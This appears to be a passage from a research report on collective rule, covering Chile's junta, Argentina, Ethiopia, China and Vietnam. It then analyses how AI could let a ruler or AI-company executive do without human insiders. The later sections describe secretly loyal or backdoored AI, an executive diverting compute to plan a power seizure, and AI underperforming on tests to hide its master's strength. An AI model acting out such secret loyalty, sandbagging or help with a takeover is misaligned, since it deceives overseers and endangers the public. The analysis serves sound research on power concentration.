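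In Paine's model a ruler faces an opposition, but the reasoning also applies to co-rulers. A ruler who expects a partner to use new strength against him may prefer to fight now, while he still has the advantage. But a partner who can defend his share also makes the power-sharing deal harder to break. Sharing power is therefore safest when it leaves the partner strong enough to defend his share but not to take over. An independent treasury or a distant province might do this better than command of the capital's garrison.

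### Chile: four commanders with a veto each

On 11 September 1973 the heads of Chile's armed forces and national police overthrew President Salvador Allende and formed a junta. General Augusto Pinochet led the army, Admiral José Merino the navy, General Gustavo Leigh the air force and General César Mendoza the police. Each had his own officers, bases and chain of command.

Robert Barros's *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* concludes that the commanders in Chile's junta continued to rule collectively for sixteen and a half years. Most scholars have described the period as the rise of one man, and Barros held the same view when he began his research. A retired officer then lent him the junta's verbatim minutes.

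His case rests on rules that the junta adopted in 1974 and 1975. They gave executive power to Pinochet, the junta's president, but the whole junta kept the power to make laws and amend the constitution, and every member had to sign each law or amendment. Each commander could therefore block a law that would have weakened him, including any law to abolish the veto. The rules did nothing for people outside the junta. When the four commanders agreed, no court restrained them, and judges failed to protect Chileans from the killings and torture that followed the coup.

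Pinochet did gain a great deal of personal power:

- At first the commanders had considered taking turns as president, but by the end of 1974 he held the office with no date for giving it up.
- He decided which army officers to promote and which to retire, so no rival could rise within his own service.
- The secret police, DINA, reported to him in practice.
- As president he ran the government from day to day and appointed its ministers.

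The air force, led by Leigh, resisted Pinochet most. Pinochet and Leigh nearly clashed openly in August 1975, and Pinochet apparently gave way, according to *Intelligence Memorandum 0767/75*, a CIA report that the U.S. State Department later published. Early in 1978, Pinochet held a plebiscite to show that Chileans supported him against foreign criticism. At least two of his colleagues had not agreed to it, according to the Transnational Institute's *Letelier Probe Threatens Pinochet Rule*, an article by critics of the regime, and Leigh publicly called the idea stupid. That July, Leigh told an Italian newspaper that the junta should set a timetable for returning to civilian rule.

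Pinochet, Merino and Mendoza removed the air force commander, Gustavo Leigh, from the junta on 24 July 1978, declaring him unfit for office. The Associated Press reported that this was the first change in the junta since the coup. Most of the air force's generals left with Leigh, and his dismissal almost set off a military revolt.

This removed Pinochet's most determined opponent but did not give him sole rule. He needed the other two commanders to do it, and the air force kept its seat and its veto. Fernando Matthei, the general who took over, had been Pinochet's health minister, so Pinochet had good reason to expect him to be easier to handle. Matthei owed his promotion to Pinochet, but it gave him command of the air force and so power of his own. Stalin, by contrast, could replace the rivals he expelled from the Politburo with men who depended on him for everything.

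The navy and air force also blocked Pinochet's attempts to combine executive and legislative power. Barros reads the 1980 constitution as the compromise that ended this dispute. It gave Pinochet an eight-year term as president from March 1981, so many people saw it as a way to keep him in office. He left the junta, and an army general he nominated took his seat. In return, the junta could no longer change the constitution on its own, and in 1988 voters would accept or reject a single candidate chosen by the commanders. A new constitutional court could overrule the junta, and in 1985 it required an independent tribunal to supervise the 1988 vote.

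### The night of the plebiscite

The commanders chose Pinochet as their candidate, and on 5 October 1988 he lost by 54.7% to 43%. The best-known account of what he did next is a US Defense Intelligence Agency report from later that month, *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite*.

Early in the evening the government stopped sending the official results to the junta, so its members had to follow the count through the opposition's figures. Around midnight Merino was about to go to bed, but the others insisted on seeing Pinochet. Matthei and Rodolfo Stange, who had replaced Mendoza as head of the police, had already discussed in general terms the possibility that Pinochet would try to overturn a No victory. As he arrived at the palace, Matthei told reporters that the No side seemed to have won, because he wanted to leave Pinochet with fewer options.

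The meeting began at 1.05 a.m. Pinochet had a document ready for the commanders to sign that would give him extraordinary powers, and he spoke of having the armed forces seize the capital. Matthei refused. When Pinochet asked again, Matthei told him that he had had his chance as the official candidate and lost. Stange then refused, as did Humberto Gordon, the general who held the army's seat. Pinochet accepted defeat and handed over the presidency in March 1990.

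The agency marked its report as unevaluated intelligence and noted that other versions were already in the press. The account also makes Matthei look good, and he may have been the source of much of it. Pinochet also faced obstacles other than the junta. According to the National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the police had already refused an order to lift a cordon that kept demonstrators off the streets, so the disorder Pinochet wanted as a pretext never came. American officials had warned the Chilean army against cancelling the vote, and millions of Chileans knew the result.

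Even so, Pinochet, who commanded the largest armed force in the country, thought he needed his colleagues' signatures. Gordon's refusal suggests that Pinochet could not count on his own generals either. In an earlier article, *Personalization and Institutional Constraints* (2001), Barros argues that Pinochet never had the supremacy people attributed to him, and the night of the plebiscite is strong evidence for this. By this report's definition, Chile remained under collective rule, though one member had far more power than the rest.

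### Argentina and Ethiopia

When Argentina's armed forces seized power in March 1976, they set out to prevent any one officer from dominating. The commanders of the army, navy and air force formed a junta that stood above the president and could dismiss him. The three services divided ministries, provincial governorships and even television channels among themselves, and each supplied three of the nine officers on the committee that reviewed laws. Presidents and commanders were to serve fixed terms.

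Nobody became a personal ruler, but the arrangement worked badly. The army, navy and air force each ran their own parts of the state and their own secret prisons, and they blocked one another's policies. General Jorge Videla served as president for five years. His successor, Roberto Viola, lasted less than nine months before the junta replaced him with Leopoldo Galtieri, who also kept command of the army. In April 1982 Galtieri's junta invaded the Falkland Islands, and the generals forced him out days after the British won in June. The army then chose the next president alone, and the navy and air force left the junta for several months. An elected government took over in December 1983.

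In September 1974, a military committee called the Derg deposed Ethiopia's emperor, Haile Selassie. It had about 120 members, mostly junior officers and ordinary soldiers. Units across the country had sent them to the capital as delegates, so they represented troops they did not command.

The Derg soon began killing its own leaders. Its first chairman, General Aman Andom, died in November 1974 when soldiers came to arrest him, and the Derg had about 60 former officials and officers shot the same night. In December 1976 his successor, Tafari Benti, and his allies reorganised the committee to reduce the power of its vice-chairman, Major Mengistu Haile Mariam. Tafari had majority support, but the head of the palace guard was loyal to Mengistu. On 3 February 1977 the guards seized Tafari and several colleagues during a meeting and killed them. Mengistu became chairman within days. That November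 he had his remaining deputy, Atnafu Abate, executed, and he ruled until rebels drove him out in 1991.

| | Chile, 1973–90 | Argentina, 1976–83 | Ethiopia, 1974–77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did members command their own forces? | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
| Agreed terms of office | None until 1981, then eight years for the president | Yes, though the junta cut some short | None |
| Worst fate of an ousted member under the regime | Forced retirement | Forced retirement | Death |
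| How collective rule ended | Handover to elected civilians | Handover after losing a war | One member killed his rivals |

Agreed terms of office seem to have mattered least. Chile's junta held together even though it had none for its first seven years, and Argentina's officers ousted a president before his agreed term ended.

Separate commands probably mattered most, because they also made it riskier to attack a colleague. Leigh's dismissal nearly caused a revolt, and his colleagues must have known that killing him might well start one. In Ethiopia nobody answered Aman's death with force, so Mengistu had reason to think he could kill the next chairman too. The members who might have objected had no troops in the capital to protect them, and once Tafari was dead, anyone who spoke up could expect to be killed as well.

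The cases differ in other ways. The Derg was fighting rebels in Eritrea and armed opponents in the capital, and Somalia invaded in July 1977. Emergencies like these make it easier to present a rival as a traitor. Chile's and Argentina's officers had also spent their careers in services with settled ranks, whereas the Derg had helped to destroy its army's hierarchy. The three cases do show that a majority on a committee is little protection when the minority controls the guards, but they are too few to show how much of the result came from separate commands.

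### China after Mao

China's leaders after Mao Zedong relied on understandings within a single party, since none of them commanded a separate army as Merino or Matthei did. Deng Xiaoping, the dominant leader from the late 1970s, blamed Mao's disasters partly on the concentration of power in one person. The constitution of 1982 limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. Later leaders divided policy areas among the Politburo Standing Committee, the five to nine men at the top of the party. From 2002, members who were 68 or older at a party congress retired. Former members were also supposed to be safe from prosecution.

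These norms never bound Deng himself. He never held the party's top post, yet he and other retired or semi-retired elders removed two party leaders, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989.

The elders may also have made the norms work. In research summarised on the news site The World, Andrew Leber, Christopher Carothers and Matthew Reichert argue that a new leader is less likely to take over completely when an old guard can still supervise him. Retired leaders have spent decades placing protégés, and they can act against a successor if they trust one another enough to coordinate. Jiang Zemin, for example, gave up the party leadership to Hu Jintao in 2002 but chaired the body that commands the armed forces until 2004, and his allies sat on Hu's Standing Committee. By the time Xi Jinping took over in 2012, many of the people who had restrained Hu were old or retired. Hu, who handed Xi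 leadership of the party and the army at the same time, had too little authority to take their place.

Xi then broke the understandings one by one. In 2015 a court sentenced Zhou Yongkang, a former Standing Committee member, to life in prison. In March 2018 the National People's Congress abolished the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to 2. The presidency is the least powerful of Xi's three main posts, and the constitution had set no term limit for the other two, party leader and chairman of the Central Military Commission, so the vote mattered mainly as a sign that nobody would defend the old rule. In October 2022 Xi took a third term as party leader and filled the Standing Committee with men who owed their rise to him.

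The purges then reached the top of the armed forces. The Central Military Commission appointed in 2022 had seven members, including Xi. He removed Li Shangfu, the defence minister, in 2023. The party expelled He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen, and Miao Hua, who oversaw political loyalty in the forces, in October 2025. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of the senior vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. That left Xi and one other active member. Zhang was a combat veteran whose father had served with Xi's, and observers had considered him one of Xi's closest military allies.

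Leber, Carothers and Reichert treat Xi's anti-corruption purges as a result of his power rather than its cause. They could be both, since each purge also leaves fewer people who could resist the next. Xi can remove the country's most senior general without visible resistance, so he looks very much like the head of an established autocracy, even if he feels insecure, as some analysts infer from the latest removals. The main reason for doubt is secrecy, because outsiders would probably not learn of a failed attempt to stop him.

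China had a council, retirement ages and a term limit, much as the theory recommends. Xi broke the rules openly, but by then the people who might have punished him had retired, gone to prison or come to depend on him.

### Vietnam since 2024

Vietnam's Communist Party has usually divided its four highest posts (party general secretary, state president, prime minister and chair of the National Assembly) among four people. Its Central Committee, with about 180 voting members, has also been more willing than China's to overrule the leaders. In 2012 the committee refused the Politburo's request to discipline the prime minister, Nguyen Tan Dung.

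An anti-corruption campaign then upset this balance. Between January 2023 and May 2024, two presidents and a chair of the National Assembly resigned, and the Politburo lost about a third of the members chosen in 2021. To Lam headed the Ministry of Public Security, which carried out many of the investigations. He became president in May 2024 and general secretary that August, after Nguyen Phu Trong died in office. Like Beria, he had come from the organisation that kept files on his colleagues, but To Lam's colleagues promoted him instead of removing him.

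Since then Lam has brought former police officials into senior positions, cut the number of ministries and merged 63 provinces and cities into 34, which opened up many appointments at once. But in October 2024 he gave up the presidency to Luong Cuong, an army general. At the party congress of January 2026 Lam won a full term as general secretary, and observers expected him to take back the presidency that spring.

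Holding both posts would not by itself end collective rule, since Trong held both from 2018 to 2021 and his colleagues still denied him his preferred successor. Control of investigations and appointments is a better measure, and by that measure Vietnam has moved a long way towards personal rule since 2024, though probably not as far as China. The army has its own businesses, a large bloc on the Central Committee and an old rivalry with the police, so Lam still has to bargain with people he did not appoint.

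## How AI could let a ruler do without insiders

To Lam and Xi Jinping still govern through other people. To remove a disgraced general, they need people to arrest him, read his messages and take over his troops, and any of these people might refuse or warn him. Co-rulers who want to stop a colleague need insiders too. The men who arrested Beria in 1953 needed officers, and Khrushchev's allies needed military pilots in 1957. If AI could do this work, a ruler might no longer have to win over the people who have often decided such struggles.

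### What insiders cost a ruler

Selectorate theory explains how a leader's need for supporters shapes what he does with power. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) define two groups in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, which in a dictatorship may mean senior officers or members of the ruling party. The winning coalition is the smallest group of these people whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

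In one example, a leader has $1,000 to spend. She can buy a public good worth $20 to everyone in the country, or she can hand the money to her winning coalition. If the coalition has ten members, they would prefer the money because each could get up to $100, but a hundred members would get only $10 each and prefer the public good. A leader with a small coalition therefore tends to buy off a few people instead of governing well.

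The size of the coalition also affects how much the leader can keep. A challenger can promise insiders the whole budget if they desert the leader, but once in office he will choose the supporters he likes best, who may not include the deserters. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) derive from this a condition that a ruler must meet to stay in power.

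This simplified version uses invented numbers and only cash payments. Suppose the budget is $1,000 a year, the selectorate has 20 members, and everyone values next year's income at 80% of this year's. An insider who stays gets a payment *z* every year, which is worth 5*z* to him. If he deserts, he gets an equal share of the whole budget this year. After that, he has only a *W* in 20 chance of a place in the new ruler's coalition of *W* people, so his later income is worth 4*z* × *W*/20. The ruler has to make *z* large enough that staying is at least as good as deserting.

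| Insiders the ruler needs (*W*) | Total the ruler must pay | Payment to each insider |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1,000 | $50 |
| 10 | $333 | $33 |
| 5 | $250 | $50 |
| 2 | $217 | $109 |
| 1 | $208 | $208 |
| 0 | $0 | none |

A ruler who needs all 20 insiders has to give them the whole budget, because nobody can replace them. Needing only ten saves two-thirds of it. Needing fewer than ten saves little more, and the ruler has to pay each remaining insider more, because a challenger who needs only one person can offer that person the whole budget. The ruler can keep the whole budget only by needing nobody. If AI replaced every insider except one engineer who could shut it down, that engineer would have a very strong bargaining position.

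Selectorate theory assumes that every member of the selectorate has equal weight and that the leader can replace one with another. This describes colonels and officials better than co-rulers. Pinochet could remove Leigh from the junta, but the next head of the air force had the same veto.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary citizens. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that, when threatened with revolution, governments with income that needs little work from citizens, such as oil revenue or foreign aid, cut public goods and were more likely to become more authoritarian. Governments without such income provided more public goods and became more democratic. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a future in which AI and humanoid robots end the mutual dependence of elites and workers, though he calls this a tail risk. Oil is only a partial guide to that future,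 because an oil-rich ruler still needs human soldiers, while AI might provide both the revenue and the soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that oil-rich states use their wealth to keep the loyalty of elites and the military, and that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security apparatus.

### Why a few soldiers can be enough

Soldiers can stop a coup by refusing to join it, but each has to guess what the others will do. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded, for example by seizing the radio station and announcing that the generals support it. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it starts to look true.

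This explains both how very small forces can take over a country and why a coup would be hard in the United States. Forethought's examples of small forces succeeding are Dahomey (now Benin), where 60 soldiers deposed the president in 1967, and Ghana, where ten carried out the coup of 1981. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president who asked a unit to break the law could not count on its obedience.

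AI forces would remove much of this guesswork for anyone who had set the forces' loyalties in advance. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only 10% of them if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Cautious designers might well build military AI to do nothing when it was unclear who was in charge, which could make a coup easier.

### How AI could come to obey one person

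Forethought's three risk factors, which are singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access, could each free a ruler from insiders in a different way.

Singular loyalty could arise from decisions that seem reasonable at the time. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction, even a harmful one. Some engineers ask for ethical limits, but managers reject them, saying they would hurt productivity. In another scenario, an army facing a rival power buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody settles which takes priority, so in some situations the robots will obey an illegal order.

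Deciding when a military AI should refuse an order is difficult because laws, orders and moral norms often conflict, and the AI may not know enough about recent events to judge whether an order is lawful. People may also be reluctant to let a weapon decide that its commander is wrong. A leader could exploit this uncertainty by having AI advisers search for a legal argument that the army's AI would accept, even if human officers would not take it seriously.

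Who held power in a ruling group would depend on whom these systems obeyed. If the co-rulers in charge of the police and the army each had robots that answered to them, the group would consist of several people with forces of their own, much like the Chilean junta. If all the robots answered to the chairman instead, collective rule might end before anyone used them.

A secretly loyal AI would work for its real master even in situations nobody had planned for. Forethought distinguishes this from a backdoor, which changes an AI's behaviour in a few rare situations. Current experiments fall well short of secret loyalty. In one by Anthropic, which Davidson described to 80,000 Hours, an AI wrote secure code when it could see that the year was 2023 but inserted weaknesses when it was 2024. Davidson thought testers could probably detect a hidden agenda in the systems of the time by trying many inputs.

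It is unclear whether detection will keep up. Tools for finding hidden loyalties should improve, but auditors may not get to see enough of the system to use them. Auditing would be especially difficult for co-rulers, who would have to trust whoever carried it out. Lepidus commanded his soldiers until they changed sides, but a co-ruler whose AI army was secretly loyal to a colleague would never have controlled it, and he might find out only when he gave it an order.

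Audits can also shift power from one person to another. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, gave an example in a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi. A well-meaning company might hide a loyalty in its systems so that it could switch them off if a government misused them to seize power. An audit that removed the hidden loyalty would also remove this check. Similarly, if the chairman of a ruling group openly controlled its AI, a search for hidden loyalties would leave his control untouched.

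Davidson estimates that the leader of an AI company, with exclusive access to its AI, could eventually divert 1% of the company's computing power and have the equivalent of a million highly capable people planning a seizure of power. No plotter has ever had that much help, and none of these AIs could leak the plan.

Outsiders already see new models late. According to Forethought, Anthropic developed one version of its Claude model between January and March 2024 and released it that June. An executive might demand unmonitored access, saying that it would make him more productive or reduce legal risk. Once AI did the company's research, few colleagues would have the access needed to notice misuse. If the AI were also secretly loyal to him, he could tell it to do badly on tests. His colleagues might then greatly underestimate his power, which would matter even if his lead never grew.

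### Rebellion with a one in ten chance

In the earlier example, the leader could cut his allies' share of power from 0.5 to 0.22 in three steps but not in one, because at the start a coup had a 50% chance of winning them a 0.7 share.

Suppose obedient AI forces reduce a coup's chance of success to 10%. Rebellion is then worth only 0.07 to the allies, so the leader could openly cut them from 0.5 to 0.08 in one step and they would accept it. The same is true over three years, when they would get a total of 0.24 by accepting the cut and could expect 0.21 by rebelling.

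But the allies might see the AI forces coming and act first. If they wait and the leader gets his forces next year, they will have 0.5 this year and 0.08 in each of the next two, a total of 0.66. If they wait and he never gets the forces and keeps the bargain, they will have 1.5. Rebelling now, while a coup still has a 50% chance of success, is worth 1.05. On these numbers, rebelling is the better choice if they think he has more than about a 54% chance of getting the forces. The threshold was about 78% for a leader who might be cheating slowly. A ruler may therefore be in most danger shortly before his AI forces are ready.

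The ruler also has to convince his allies that a coup is now less likely to succeed, because even with a 90% chance of defeating one, he would prefer not to face it. If they think his robots are unreliable, they may still fight. They will have little evidence either way if the robots have never been in combat.

### Losing insiders is different from losing co-rulers

The fall from 50% to 10% is based on the assumption that the allies' strength came from people AI has replaced. That would be true of a minister who could resist only because he had friends among the chairman's officers, but much less true of a co-ruler with loyal AI forces of his own.

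Humberto Gordon and Fernando Matthei were among the men who refused Pinochet on the night of Chile's plebiscite. Gordon held the army's seat in the junta, but Pinochet was his commander. Matthei commanded the air force. With a loyal AI army, Pinochet could have ignored Gordon, because he would no longer have needed generals to pass on his orders. But he would still have had to worry about Matthei's aircraft, especially if they obeyed Matthei as reliably as the army obeyed Pinochet.

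Separate AI systems could make some co-rulers more secure. Lepidus fell because his soldiers went over to Octavian, which a loyal AI army would not have done. If three rulers with powers of 3, 4 and 5 all replaced their soldiers with machines of equal strength, none of them could safely join a purge, as was already true with soldiers. Acemoglu and colleagues treat power as something a ruler simply has, which may describe loyal machines better than soldiers.

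But human insiders also make it harder for co-rulers to attack one another. If soldiers dislike killing people from their own country, as Singh argues, a ruler who orders them to attack a colleague's troops should expect some to refuse. He also has to tell enough people about the plan that somebody may warn the colleague. AI forces could remove both obstacles. Giving each co-ruler his own AI forces would therefore protect him from desertion but might expose him to a sudden attack.

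A rough test of whether AI has weakened a co-ruler is to ask what he could still do if every soldier and official obeyed the chairman. A co-ruler who owned the only large chip factory could still stop production, but one whose power came from 500 researchers willing to follow him to another company would have no power left once the group no longer needed researchers.

If rulers shared an AI system, whoever administered it could gain an advantage over the others, much as Stalin gained power over his colleagues by choosing the officials they all relied on. The administrator would not have to find any officials. Forethought's work-in-progress note *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if a private company built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. It argues that the AI would by default serve either the chief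 executive or the company's system of governance. Serving the chief executive would probably lead to autocracy. Serving the system of governance would also be risky, because the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or start ignoring it.

### OpenAI in 2017 and 2023

OpenAI's founders argued about whether one person might control AGI long before they had anything like it. In 2017 they agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money. OpenAI (2024) says that Elon Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and to be chief executive. In an email of 20 September, published by Tech Emails, two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, they also told Sam Altman,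 the other candidate to lead the company, that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement.

Each side had something the other needed. According to OpenAI, Musk withheld funding during the talks, and another investor had to cover salaries. Sutskever and Brockman could refuse Musk because he wanted them to build the technology. They rejected his terms, he left in 2018, and Altman later became chief executive. Much of this history comes from OpenAI's defence against Musk's lawsuit, so it probably shows the company's motives in a good light. The emails are better evidence because they predate the lawsuit.

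The dispute at OpenAI in November 2023 tested how much its staff mattered. OpenAI was by then a nonprofit whose board controlled a for-profit company. On 17 November four of the six directors, including Sutskever, used their legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive and remove Brockman as chairman of the board. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to join him. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal, and only one of the directors who had removed him stayed on the board.

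The employees' threat to leave worked because the company would have been worth very little without its researchers. But they could not have decided the matter alone. Microsoft offered them jobs and had the computers they would need, so it acted much like a co-ruler with resources of its own. Many employees also had money at stake, since the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares.

OpenAI's staff used their power to rescue Altman, the chief executive, from the board that was supposed to restrain him. Insiders can keep a ruler in office as well as remove him, as they did for Khrushchev in 1957. If AI had done all of OpenAI's research in 2023, the staff's letter threatening to quit would have had little effect. Whoever controlled the computers and the passwords might then have won. That could have been the board, which had the law on its side, or Altman, if the systems had obeyed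 him.

Insiders can also matter because of what they know. According to Fortune (2023), Reuters reported during the crisis that several researchers had written to the board about a new AI they thought might threaten humanity. Only people who worked on the system could have written such a letter, whatever influence it had.

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Sutskever left that May, and Mira Murati, who had briefly replaced Altman as chief executive, left in September. Fortune (2025) says that the ChatGPT boom had already strengthened Altman's position and weakened Sutskever's. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as shareholders. The nonprofit took a stake of about 26% and kept the right to appoint the corporation's directors. On paper, a board can still remove the chief executive, as it could in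 2023, but its members would know what happened to the directors who tried.

### Who would still have to cooperate

A ruler with loyal AI might still need engineers to maintain it, companies to supply its chips and guards to protect the data centres. Some of these people could constrain him sooner than others. A guard could let an attacker in at any time, but if a supplier refused to sell new chips, the ruler could go on using the ones he already has, probably for years.

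Chips would still be a serious weakness for a ruler who wanted to keep up with foreign rivals. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that only TSMC, a Taiwanese company, could make the most advanced ones. In its note on world government, Forethought suggests that other countries could threaten to withhold essential components from a leading AI project. Within a ruling group, the same threat would help any co-ruler who controlled the supply. In the selectorate example, too, a ruler has to pay the most to the last people he can't replace.

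How long a ruler would need other people depends largely on robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in 2025, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But it adds that robots would need much more technical progress to match people at every task. Until then, a ruler might have AI that could plan the defence of his palace but still need people to guard it.

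AI systems might also refuse unlawful orders, if developers yield to the pressure that Forethought expects. This is the best reason to doubt that automation would necessarily benefit whoever is in charge, and such refusals could stop a takeover. They would protect co-rulers less after a takeover, because the rulers would then make the law. If the chairman's decrees counted as law, a law-abiding AI would obey him. A group that had seized power with AI would also know that at least some of its systems had not refused to help.

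Human disobedience has sometimes prevented disaster. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether military AI could allow the same kind of disobedience. An AI could refuse orders only if its builders had made that possible, and a ruler would have reason to prefer a robot army that couldn't refuse.

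*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) makes nearly the opposite objection, that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure because even the harshest regime cannot threaten an AI or force it to confess. A dictator controls officials partly through fear, so he would lose one of his main tools. If he could not shape an AI's goals reliably, he would need people to watch it, and they would be powerful insiders. The argument is much weaker if developers learn to control AI systems' goals, since a ruler does not need to frighten an AI that already obeys. Nobody yet knows how reliable that control will be.

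### How far AI has replaced insiders

No government has yet shown that it can do without human soldiers, police or officials. According to Forethought, the military AI systems of early 2025 were designed to follow instructions, and human operators were responsible for staying within the law. Davidson said at about the same time that hundreds of people helped develop a model such as GPT-5, and that anyone who tried to make it serve a small group would risk being reported.

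Work published since then still mostly describes what may happen. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* predicts that military leaders will conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and possibly cheaper. In *Tearing at the Seams*, von Knebel (2026) finds that large-scale automation of labour threatens democracies most, while military automation and cheaper repression contribute to strengthening autocrats. Hadshar told Qureshi that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its late-2025 level forever.

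AI is unlikely to replace all insiders at once. Davidson expects AI research to be among the first work that AI takes over, because automating it would be very profitable and the people who build AI know the work well. Soldiers and guards would probably be replaced later, since that also requires capable robots. The head of an AI company might therefore stop depending on his researchers years before a president stopped depending on his army. If the two ruled together in the meantime, the president would still have to worry about a mutiny, but staff protests would no longer threaten the executive.

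## Whether a lead in AI would keep growing

Two co-rulers with separate AI systems might start out equally powerful but be very unequal a year later, because one system might improve faster even if nobody plotted anything. A lead of one month could be harmless or decisive, depending on how AI improves.

### Three ways a lead can change

If two rulers' AI systems both double in power every four months and one is a month ahead, the leading system stays 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, times as powerful as the other. To outweigh two equally matched colleagues together, a ruler would need a system more than twice as powerful as each of theirs, which at this pace takes a lead of more than four months.

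If the systems grow at different rates, the ratio keeps changing. When the leader's growth rate exceeds the follower's by *g* per month, the ratio after *t* months is

starting ratio × e^(*gt*)

Suppose the leader's AI doubles in power every four months and the follower's every six. In a year the leader's AI grows eightfold and the follower's fourfold, so the ratio between them doubles, and it doubles again every year after that. But if the leader's AI starts twice as powerful and the rates are reversed, the follower catches up in a year.

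Growth might also keep getting faster, because better AI builds better AI. A simple formula for this is power = *k*/(*T* − *t*), which rises without limit as the time *t* approaches a date *T*. Nothing real can become infinitely powerful, so something would have to slow the growth before then, but the formula shows what could happen on the way. Here two rulers follow the same curve, one a month behind the other:

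| Months the leader has left before *T* | Leader's power divided by follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 | 1.08 |
| 6 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 |

The follower is no worse at building AI than the leader and reaches every milestone exactly one month later, but he goes from having almost as much power as the leader to having a third as much.

A single jump in pace has a milder effect of the same kind. Suppose each system starts doubling every two months instead of every four once it is good enough to do research. The leader's AI reaches that point a month before the other, which raises the ratio from 1.19 to 1.41, where it stays. If a new kind of chip had sped up both systems on the same day, the ratio would have stayed at 1.19 and the lead would have shrunk to two weeks. The effect of a speed-up therefore depends on whether it comes from each ruler's own AI or from something they all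 get at once.

### How soon the strongest could outweigh the rest

Three rulers with powers 3, 4 and 5 can go on sharing power because none of them is stronger than the other two combined. If the strongest gains 5% a month on his colleagues, he passes their combined 7 after log(7/5) ÷ log(1.05) months, or about seven. At 1% a month he would need nearly three years, and at 10% about three and a half months.

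This assumes all of his power comes from AI. If half of it came from an army that grew no stronger relative to the others, he would need about a year. Rulers with large conventional forces therefore have more time to respond to a growing lead than rulers who depend on AI alone.

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, all three rulers stay until one ruler's power passes 7, and then he expels the other two. But everyone's power is fixed in the model, and rulers who could see the change coming would have reason to act before it happened.

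### Why the others may strike or submit early

The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell have attributed some wars to the fact that countries, like co-rulers, cannot bind themselves to keep their promises. A country that expects its rival to grow stronger may attack while it still has a good chance of winning, even if both would prefer a peaceful deal.

A simplified example shows why generosity may not help the leader. As before, suppose a successful coup would win his allies 0.7 of the regime's resources, but this time every year from now on. A coup today has a 50% chance of success, and the allies value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. A coup now is therefore worth 0.35 a year to them on average, or 3.5 in total after discounting. The most he can offer them this year is all the regime's resources, worth 1. From next year, they can count on getting only what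 a coup would be worth by then.

If their chance of success is going to fall to 40%, taking the offer is worth 1 + 2.52 = 3.52, which is just enough for them to accept. If it is going to fall to 30%, the offer is worth only 2.89, and they should rebel even though he is giving them all he has. A leader can therefore keep his colleagues from rebelling with such offers while power shifts slowly, but perhaps not if the shift is fast.

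The position of ruler 3, the weakest, changes most. With fixed powers, he would help ruler 4 expel ruler 5 only if he thought 4 was at least 58% likely to keep faith with him afterwards. But if he knows that 5 will expel him in seven months, waiting gets him just under a quarter of the resources until then and nothing afterwards. Helping 4 expel 5 at once gets him three-sevenths if 4 keeps faith. Over five years, he does better by joining 4 if 4 is more than about 6% likely to keep faith. Ruler 5 might try to prevent this by recruiting him against 4 first.

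An early strike would probably leave one ruler whether or not it worked. If it failed, the leader could remove the colleagues who had attacked him. If it succeeded, rulers 3 and 4 would remain, and ruler 4 would have more than half of their combined power. Submission would also leave one ruler. A colleague who thinks he has already lost his chance may give up his forces in return for a pension, although nobody could make the leader keep paying it.

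Several rulers could remain if an attack slowed the leader without removing him. Suppose his colleagues wrecked some of his data centres and cut his power from 5 to 4.5. All three could still balance one another, but if his power grew 5% a month, it would pass the others' combined 7 in about nine months unless they struck again. They would also have to avoid leaving him with less than 1, because the ruler with 4 would then outweigh the other two together.

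They might have to decide this quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and points out that human decisions would not speed up to match. It cites Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and believed the participants would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

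### How much AI now speeds up AI research

Whether leads will grow depends partly on whether AI is already helping to build better AI. The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Between August and October 2026, its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees.

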